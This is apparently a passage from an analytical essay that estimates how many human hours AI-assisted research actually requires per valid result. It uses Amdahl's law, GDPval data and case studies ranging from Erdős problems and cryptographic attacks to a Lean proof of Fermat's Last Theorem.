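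| 25% | 22 hours (1.8 times) | 30 hours (1.3 times) |
| 12.5% | 40 hours (no gain) | 56 hours (slower than without AI) |

More review can therefore be worthwhile. If a better agent doubled the yield to 50% while its subtler mistakes doubled the review time, the group would spend 17 hours per finding instead of 22. But the hours per finding can rise when candidates become so easy to produce that people ask for more speculative ones. The yield then falls, and the group spends most of its time rejecting ideas it would never have looked into before.

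Yield and review time also affect each other. If the longer review showed that one of the five findings was false, the yield would fall to 20% and the hours per result would rise to 6.5 ÷ 0.2 + 4 = 36.5, for a speed-up of only 1.1 times. The original figure of 22 hours would then have been too low, because the group had counted the false finding as a valid result.

### Amdahl's law and GDPval

Suppose instead that the agent produced only valid candidates that needed no repair. People would still spend 4.5 hours on each one, so the speed-up could not exceed 40 ÷ 4.5, or 8.9 times. A faster model would not raise this limit unless it also reduced the time people spent on set-up, supervision or review.

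This is a form of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a share f of a job can't go any faster, and the rest becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

However large k becomes, the speed-up stays below 1 ÷ f. For example, if a quarter of a job stays manual, the whole job can't get more than four times as fast.

Lijo adapts Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work by dividing the time a task takes unaided by the time people spend specifying it, waiting and checking. In Amdahl's version, the slow part already belonged to the old job, whereas checking an AI's draft is new work. If checking takes longer than the old job did, using AI slows the work down.

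OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the 100-fold speed-up, warned that the figure left out human oversight, further attempts and the work of putting the output to use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported the times needed for this calculation for 220 of its tasks. Experts estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average without AI, and other experts checked these estimates. Graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work the first time they saw the task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft.

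If every draft were good enough to use, a task would take an expert 113.5 minutes: 4.5 for the model to respond and 109 for review. The same task takes 404 minutes by hand, so the speed-up would be 3.56 times. A model that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7, because review alone takes 27% as long as doing the whole task by hand.

Many drafts were not good enough. Graders rated GPT-5's work better than the human expert's in 39% of comparisons. If the expert redoes the whole task in the other 61%, the average time is

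4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

and the speed-up is 1.12 times. Lijo points out that correcting a rejected draft could take anywhere from almost no time to a full redo, so the data support any speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

The lower end is probably too pessimistic. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review drafts that had lost to human work, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If experts redid only that 29% and used the rest unchanged, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

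An expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one succeeds. The hours-per-result formula gives the time this takes, with set-up, specifying, steering and repair all set to zero. For GPT-5, the result is 113.5 ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes, or a speed-up of 1.39 times. Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculations for three other OpenAI models.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one try and then a redo | Speed-up, repeated tries |
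|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The models' ranking by speed reverses once the time spent reviewing and redoing work is included. GPT-4o produced drafts fastest, but an expert who kept requesting drafts until one was good would review eight for each good one and take more than twice as long as without AI. GPT-5 was the slowest of the four models at drafting but saved the most time overall.

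Some assumptions behind these figures make AI look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues note that an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. Other assumptions make AI look better than it is. The calculation includes no time for writing the prompt, although GPT-5 did worse when its prompts left out context. If a full prompt took 30 minutes to write, the ceiling would fall from 3.56 to 2.8 times. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, and it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes.

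All of these figures date from autumn 2025, and later models have done much better on quality. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of comparisons, and that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, did so in 84.9%. Both percentages include ties, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%.

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as experts, a far lower figure than its earlier one. That would mean up to 37 minutes per draft if the unaided time were still 404 minutes. If review still took 109 minutes and experts redid everything except the wins and ties, the speed-up would be at least 1.5 times. On the same assumptions, it would be about 2.4 times for GPT-5.5, even if its drafts took no time. Better drafts have brought the speed-up closer to its limit, but only faster review can raise that limit much. The calculation can't yet cover the newest models because OpenAI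 reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes.

### What researchers have saved

GDPval's tasks are professional work with clear instructions. Evidence reviews, which find and summarise the existing studies on a question, are closer to research. They also have distinct stages, so researchers can see which stages AI speeds up.

*AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in April 2025, compares two reviews that the government commissioned in 2024. Two researchers reviewed how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, using the same briefing and the same criteria for including studies. One worked without AI, while the other used several AI tools and checked and edited the output. The AI-assisted review took 23% less time, but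 its first draft was less fluent and needed more revision.

Analysing the selected studies took 56% less time with AI. If the other stages had taken equally long in both reviews, analysis would have taken up about 41% of the time in the human-only review (0.23 ÷ 0.56). By Amdahl's law, even instant analysis could then have saved no more than about 41% of the total time.

The comparison had only one researcher on each side, so the difference may partly reflect how fast each person works. DSIT treats it as a case study whose results don't generalise. The tools are also more than two years old.

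In November 2025, Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues presented *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, which brought together 56 studies that measured what AI saves in literature reviews. The median saving was 60% of the time, which seems more than enough to allow for some extra checking, but only eight data points reported time saved as a percentage. Also, 45 of the 56 studies measured only one stage, in which reviewers read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to examine further.

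If screening took a fifth of the total hours, a 60% saving on that stage would shorten the whole review by only 12%. Few of the studies covered stages in which mistakes are harder to spot. Six measured the time saved on assessing the quality of studies, and two measured the time saved on extracting data from them. Bobrowska and colleagues also found no common way of measuring savings, which makes the studies hard to compare. Some reported time, while others reported workload, for which the median saving was 65%.

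Surveys can cover more kinds of research than timed studies, but people's estimates of their own time savings are less reliable. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research.

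Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, in the same study, 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours are a gross figure, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking saves 5.25 hours net. Based on these answers, checking takes up a noticeable part of the saved time but usually leaves most of it.

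Hall also reports that 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. In 41% of answers to a separate question, scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that all of them work in the US or the UK.

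A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when AI saves everyone time. Suppose a laboratory used to think of four hypotheses a month and test all four. With AI it thinks of ten, and the time saved lets it test five. It now produces hypotheses two and a half times as fast but tests only a quarter more of them, so the backlog grows by five a month. The laboratory then also has to spend time choosing which ones to test.

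The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a shift towards safer questions. This could make an account of hours look misleadingly good, because safer questions probably produce results more often, which lowers the hours per result even if the results matter less.

Other evidence suggests that scientists check AI's work more when the task is more demanding. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required greater expertise. These figures count messages rather than hours and exclude checks made outside the chat, but they suggest that the remaining checking falls on the experts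 whose time is hardest to replace.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also concludes that the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### Twice the code, but how much more software?

Software development has more data on this problem than research does, because every code change leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

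This is evidence that faster production need not lead to worse work, but it is weaker evidence about the time saved. The firm made twice as many changes and reverted the same share, so it had about twice as many reversals to deal with. Developers may also fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. Some may have divided their work into smaller pieces because management had asked for more output.

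Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Amdahl's law could account for the gap. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and developers did it 2.8 times as fast, the release would be finished 1.3 times as fast. The remaining 64% would include design, review, testing and agreeing on what to build. But coding activity is not the same as speed, and some of the extra code may have added little to any release, so review alone may not explain the gap.

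Kwa's argument that coding agents have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' output also casts doubt on such a tight bottleneck. It combines the company's eightfold rise in merged code with the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and uses a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

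Kwa then considers a strict bottleneck, where code is useless without a matching amount of thinking, writing and experimental design. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers would gain only the half of their time that they used to spend on it. They could do twice as much of the other work, and would need only twice as much code. Since they actually wrote eight times as much, either the bottleneck is less strict or much of the code wasn't needed.

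A more general model allows for bottlenecks of different strengths. The result changes surprisingly little.

| How well code can replace other work | Required speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

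A tighter bottleneck than the first row's would require even less believable numbers. At one setting, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Anthropic could test the model and see which row is closest to the truth by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's range falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per issue, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for the central estimate would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4, and research output would then have risen by only 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's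 examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

Extra review can be added to the simple version of the model as a reduction in people's other work. If they gave up a fifth of that work to review the additional code, research output would rise by a factor of √(8 × 0.8), or about 2.5, instead of 2.8. The gain would fall to a factor of 2 only if review displaced half of their other work. Under Kwa's assumptions, review therefore reduces the benefit of AI coding at Anthropic but is unlikely to eliminate it.

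Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results suggest that those assumptions may be too generous for software in general. Under the same square-root rule, a 2.8-fold rise in coding would increase output by about 70%, but releases rose by 30%. The comparison is loose because 2.8 is the top of their range and a release is not a unit of research.

Kwa's figure is for researchers' output, which is only one input to AI progress. Computing power is another. Kwa cites a rough formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output makes progress 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress.

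### When checking itself gets cheaper

So far, review time has been either fixed or growing. But people can also use AI for checking, and if it reduces review time as much as it has reduced drafting time, the maximum speed-up will rise.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. It used 124 papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard service for feedback before sending them to a journal. The service pays its expert reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper, and 88% of the academics who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5, a different company's model, compared the reviews blind, and former journal editors judged a sample of them.

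The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers'. The lower error rate is especially relevant to human time because authors have to work through every wrong objection. An AI judge might prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked reviewers' claims against the papers.

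Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, which covered 40 cardiology manuscripts, editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

A better review doesn't necessarily show whether a paper is right. The service asked its reviewers to make constructive suggestions, not to rerun the analysis, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. An AI review can therefore save some of the time people spend on review but leave them most of the verification to do.

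For the invented research group, cutting human review from two hours to half an hour per candidate would lower the time spent on each finding from 22 hours to 16. Removing review altogether would lower it to 14 hours, because setting up, specifying, steering and repairing would still take time. That would raise the speed-up from 1.8 to 2.9 times, provided the AI caught every false finding that people would have caught.

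The group could instead use an AI reviewer to discard weak candidates before anyone reads them. If it correctly rejected eight of the 15 false ones, people would review 12 candidates instead of 20, and each finding would take 18.8 hours. But if it also rejected one of the five valid findings, the group would spend 88 hours on four findings, or 22 hours each, which would cancel the whole saving.

Machine review also takes money and time. Lijo compared a cheaper model whose drafts an AI reviewer checked with a stronger model working alone. Neither arrangement let any errors through, but the one with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much in model fees and took 3.2 times as long to run. These figures don't include human hours, and the drafts happened to contain nothing to correct. For such easy work, drafting with the stronger model was the better choice.

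Formal proof is a more complete kind of checking. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

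A proof checker changes the formula as well as the numbers in it. Because the checker rejects failed proofs automatically, people need to review only the ones that pass, and reviewing moves out of the part that the group divides by the yield:

hours per result = (set-up + specifying + steering) ÷ yield + reviewing + repair

With the invented figures, this gives 2.5 ÷ 0.25 + 2 + 4 = 16 hours. The benefit is greater when most attempts fail. At a yield of 12.5%, the group would need 26 hours per result and would still be 1.5 times as fast as without AI. If people had to review every candidate at that yield, the group would save no time.

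The two hours of review remain because someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what a developer intended. Suppose the developer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

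Even a correct statement may cover less than its readers assume. One result in Anthropic's project is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. People have to decide whether these limits fit their use of the library and which other properties are worth proving. This takes much less time than reading every line of a proof, but it requires someone who understands what the software is for.

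Most scientific claims can't be checked this way, because they are about the physical world. As Hall notes, to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. AI can help choose the most informative experiment, and laboratories can automate some of the work. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. They can be prohibitively expensive, and experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

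## The human hours behind published AI research results

Few published AI research projects include anything like a log of human hours. Some researchers report how many hours they spent, others report how many of the AI's attempts failed, and many report only how long the AI ran. To interpret any of these figures, a reader has to work out which human hours are missing.

### Projects that report human time

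Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours cover one attempt that produced one valid paper, so they are also his hours per result. He improved his chances by choosing a problem with established methods that he was confident he could solve himself. He has since moved on to more ambitious problems, "most of which fail", and typically runs four or five projects at once. His hours per result for that work would have to include the time spent on failures and could be much higher.

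The rules he set for the experiment probably added some hours. He gave Claude only text prompts and never edited a file himself, so he had to ask for changes as small as moving a label on a plot.

His appendix also lists 51,248 messages. Spread over 50 to 60 hours, that would be 14 to 17 messages a minute, so the agent must have generated most of them as it worked. A group with only message counts can't convert them into human hours.

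The speed-up depends on the comparison. The essay's summary compares two weeks with "the usual year", which would make the work about 26 times as fast. A year is roughly how long the project would take with a second-year graduate student, including time spent training the student. Schwartz's estimate of three to five months working alone is a fairer comparison, and he estimates that his own research has sped up about tenfold.

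In *Physics Is All You Need*, Nguyen recorded days and problems instead of hours. A physicist supervised Claude Code over 12 work days and 57 sessions while it wrote about 2,100 lines of code for predicting how galaxies cluster. The code's results agreed with those of an established program to within about 1%. Nguyen documented 15 supervision events, ten of which the agent resolved on its own. Twelve eight-hour days would come to 96 hours, but the physicist may have done other work on those days. The number of events doesn't give the hours either, because it doesn't show how long each one took.

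The evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues gives a breakdown of hours.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Installing the system | 5 |
| Writing the experimental template it needed | 15 |
| Thinking of starting ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results | 10 |

The researchers' figure of 3.5 hours per manuscript leaves out installation and counts four manuscripts with wrong or invented numbers. Including installation brings the total to 30 hours, or 10 hours for each of the three remaining manuscripts. The system started with 12 ideas, two of them from the researchers, and five failed because of coding errors. At most three of the 12 ideas led to a usable manuscript, and the system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts.

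Beel and colleagues estimated that similar work would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, and concluded that the system was about 3 to 11 times as fast. At 10 hours per manuscript, it would be 1 to 4 times as fast. This slightly understates the system's speed advantage, because the estimates for unaided work are for manuscripts of similarly low quality.

Set-up took 20 of the 30 hours, and a second batch could reuse much of that work. The other ten hours come to 50 minutes per idea, which leaves little time for verification. Sakana AI says a later version of the system produced a paper that passed human peer review.

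### Four new answers from 700 problems

Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems shows how much a yield depends on the test. Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left behind many unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a research agent, for about a week on the 700 problems that the database listed as open in December 2025.

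| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Answers that appear to be new | 4 |

The yield is 31.5% if a result only has to be technically correct, 6.5% if it has to answer the intended question and 2% if it also has to be new. Two of the four new answers solve only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four would be enough on its own for a research paper, though mathematicians later worked with AI to extend one into a paper.

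Feng and colleagues don't report the total human hours. Most of the mathematicians who first sorted the 212 answers were not experts in the relevant area, so they worked quickly and accepted some mistakes. Specialists then examined the remaining 27. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical work, so the total was probably large. Each hour of average grading time per answer, across the 200, would add 50 hours of human time per new result.

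The longest step was checking whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point the team believed it had nine new solutions instead of four. A proof checker such as Lean can't do this work, because a correct proof may be decades old. Other projects may be leaving out the same hours or skipping the work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found a reported method for checking novelty in only 38% of them.

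Five mathematicians graded one answer. Four accepted it, but the fifth considered a key step too loosely argued. They still disagreed after debating it, so the published paper uses a proof from another run. An account of human time should include the hours all five spent, even though they never agreed on a verdict.

### Six months of work, with a fifth of the statements wrong

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature, then writes reports on its findings. Collaborating scientists estimated that the findings from one full run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. In a separate test, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% accurate.

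Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for claims from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined and interpreted the evidence. The last figure is imprecise, because the percentages imply that only 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations. The low figure is still concerning, because a discovery usually depends on interpretation as well as calculation.

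Mitchener and colleagues also estimated the unaided time by counting tasks. An average run read 1,500 papers and carried out 166 data analyses. They allowed 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis:

1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 707 hours

The estimate comes to 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. More than half of that time is reading, and a scientist who knows the field might not need to read all 1,500 papers. If 150 were enough, the estimate would fall to 2.1 months.

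Both estimates are gross figures. Multiplying six months by 79.4% would not give the net saving, because nobody knows in advance which statements are false. A typical report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 21 of them would be wrong. If checking each claim took two hours, the same as one analysis, checking them all would take 150 to 200 hours. That would use up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the 707 hours, before anyone repaired the mistakes.

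This calculation still shows a large saving, but it omits other work. People have to collect, label and clean the data before a run, and some early runs gave different results depending on how they had prepared it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries, so a full account would also include those hours.

### Two attacks with very different checking costs

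Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that cost about the same to find. The first is an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard. The second is a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to seven of its usual ten rounds of scrambling.

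| | HAWK | Weakened AES |
|---|---|---|
| AI's working time | About 60 hours | About a week |
| Model fees | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Supervision | One researcher, who gave occasional advice over a week | One researcher, who built the agent's working environment and sent a few short prompts |
| How people could check it | By running the attack | By working through the argument |
| Human time for checking | Unknown | Nearly a month for two researchers |

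The 60 hours include the time Claude took to find, develop and test the attack, so they are not a count of human hours. The researcher worked with Claude over a week, so 40 hours would be a rough upper limit for supervision, and the real figure may be far lower. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

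The attack was easier to check because it runs from start to finish as a program, but outsiders still spent time checking it. Anthropic consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, several weeks before the announcement. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the result.

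The AES attack is far too slow for anyone to run, so people had to verify the reasoning. Two researchers each working 160 hours in a month could have spent up to 320 hours verifying it. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the attack and writing the paper. Specialists would have needed less time to learn the subject.

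The person supervising the AES work sent three substantive prompts during the main three-day search, one of which only reminded Claude to look for something worth publishing. The result needed hundreds of hours of human time, but it would appear to have needed almost none if Anthropic had reported only supervision.

These were also the strongest attacks Anthropic had found so far. The company doesn't report how many attempts failed, so nobody outside it can calculate its hours per result.

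The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that in one physics project, an unreleased OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a formula that another model had proposed. Four physicists then spent a week breaking the solution down, checking it by hand and writing the paper. If each worked 40 hours, that was 160 human hours, more than 13 times as long as the model ran.

### The preparation behind an 11-day proof

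In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check, and the program Lean did most of the checking. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents' version took 11 days and about 13 million lines of code.

Anthropic describes the human input to the mathematics as occasional high-level instructions to the agents from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as which theorem to prove soon. Its supplement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, adds that a small team started the run and that a human reviewer commented on part of the proof. The only mathematics or code people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem.

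One person working eight hours a day would have spent 88 hours over the 11 days. The actual figure was probably much lower because the person gave only occasional instructions, though the time others spent commenting would add to it. The statement needed little review because a program confirmed that it matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of proofs for Lean.

Most of the missing hours were probably spent before the run. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, names four people who built the platform, including Peng. The 11 days include neither the time they spent building it nor the time people spent on the failed attempts. Other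 projects have already used Prove2Me, so only a share of the construction time should count toward the Fermat proof.

The agents also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects by people. Someone formalising the theorem without AI could have used the same material, so the hours people spent creating it cancel out in an estimate of time saved.

However, that estimate has no reliable baseline. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task. The length of the grant doesn't show how many hours people would have worked or whether they would have finished. The comparison supports the conclusion that AI greatly shortened the calendar time, but it isn't enough to calculate a speed-up in human hours.

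### Results that people had to verify

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The number of verifiers is useful, but it doesn't measure the time they spent. Nine people would have spent 90 hours at ten hours each, or 360 hours at a 40-hour week each. Some of that work may also have been duplicated, since a famous result attracts more checking than an ordinary one. These hours belong on the separate line for outsiders.

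*An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) reports that mathematicians have since produced a shorter version of the proof, which people have verified. That work counts mainly as effort to understand the proof. A full account would also need the time OpenAI's staff spent on the proof and the number of other problems they gave the model.

The kind of work humans contributed to a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees is clearer, but the amount is not. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. This solved a problem that had been open for decades.

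In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes researchers who wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas of their work "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

By that account, people needed little time to steer the model towards the main ideas. But verification belongs in the total, and as with the AES attack, it can take hundreds of hours even when supervision takes almost none. The three may have needed far less time for it, because they were working in their own field and an algorithm may be easier to check than an attack on a cipher. Simplifying and clarifying can be counted as understanding or writing up. An estimate of the hours spent on each of the three kinds of work they named would have been enough to compare their result with others.

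### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Missing records are a bigger problem when people disagree about who made a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. If every agent ran throughout, the search used nearly 20,000 agent-hours. These figures don't measure how much people guided the search.

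Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. CNN reported his comments in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

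Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The New York Times reported this response in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it rules out the most direct ways the Copenhagen team's conversations could have influenced the search. It doesn't show how much guidance people gave, because biologists at Anthropic could have pointed the agents in a promising direction from their own knowledge. However, Mestre was judging the project from outside, and two groups that search similar data can find the same system independently. The similarity between the findings justifies asking for more information, but it doesn't prove that people steered the agents towards the answer.

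The number of human hours alone wouldn't show how much people influenced the findings. A biologist might spend 30 seconds telling the agents to concentrate on one family of enzymes, which would add almost nothing to the total but could rule out most of the places where the agents would otherwise have looked. Someone else could spend 20 hours restarting crashed agents without affecting what they found.

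To judge how autonomous the search was, an outsider would need the original instructions and every later message from a person, with the time it was sent. They would also need records of how many candidates the agents found and whether a person or an agent chose this one. Without these records, Anthropic's description and Mestre's suspicion are both hard to test. If publishing them would reveal sensitive methods, Anthropic could let an independent biologist examine them in confidence.

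The discovery also needs more verification, since as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Finding out will probably take laboratory work, and the hours people spend on it will count toward the human time behind any claim about the system's function, even if people had almost no part in the search.

### The projects compared

Feng and colleagues object that claims about AI "accelerating science" often rest on successes alone. Such claims leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors and searching the literature for earlier versions of correct ones. The table lists what is known about those hours for each project, with "unknown" marking details missing from the accounts above. Only the physics paper and the AI Scientist manuscripts have both a total for human hours and a yield.

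| Project | AI's running time | Human hours | Main hours left out | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's physics paper | 2.5 hours for the first pass; total unknown | 50–60 | Any outside checking | 1 of 1 |
| Nguyen's galaxy code | Unknown | Unknown; 12 work days | Unknown | 1 of 1 |
| AI Scientist manuscripts | Unknown | 30, including installation | Any outside checking | At most 3 of 12 ideas |
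| Erdős problems | About a week | Unknown | Grading and literature searches | 4 new answers from 200 graded |
| Kosmos | Up to 12 hours per run | Unknown | Preparing data and checking claims | Unknown; 79.4% of sampled statements accurate |
| HAWK attack | About 60 hours | Unknown; one researcher over a week | Outside checking and writing up | Unknown |
| Attack on weakened AES | About a week | Several hundred | Building the agent's working environment | Unknown |
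| OpenAI physics proof | 12 hours | Unknown; a week for four physicists | Work before the proof | Unknown |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Unknown | Building Prove2Me and failed attempts | Unknown |
| Unit distance disproof | Unknown | Unknown; nine outside verifiers | All | Unknown |
| Minimum spanning trees | Unknown | Unknown; three authors | All | Unknown |
| CRISPR-like system | 21 hours | Unknown | All, including any guidance | Unknown |

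## Using human hours per result to track research autonomy

A total such as Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours shows how much one result depended on people. To tell whether AI research is becoming more autonomous, a laboratory has to measure the same kind of work repeatedly and see whether valid results need less human time. More output alone isn't evidence of greater autonomy, because a laboratory can produce more by hiring people or running more agents.

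### Five candidate measures

The hypothetical research group spent 110 human hours on 20 candidate findings, five of which were valid. Each valid finding would have taken 40 hours without AI. Suppose the group's agents also ran for 220 hours in total, and people intervened twice per candidate.

| Measure | The group's figure | What can improve it without better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per result | 110 ÷ 5 = 22 | Easier problems or less checking |
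| Human hours as a share of unaided time | 22 ÷ 40 = 55% | An inflated estimate of the unaided time |
| Interventions per task | 2 | Fewer but longer corrections, or nobody watching |
| Unaided success rate | 0 of 20 | Giving agents easier tasks |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 220 ÷ 110 = 2 | Agents that run longer, even if they are stuck |

Human hours per result is the most direct of the five measures, but it ignores the size of the result. If the group moved from findings that would take an unaided person 40 hours each to findings that would take 400, and still spent 22 hours on each, human hours per result would stay the same, while human hours as a share of unaided time would fall from 55% to 5.5%. But that share depends on the accuracy of the estimated unaided time, and experts' estimates for CoDaS differed 18-fold. A laboratory should therefore report both measures.

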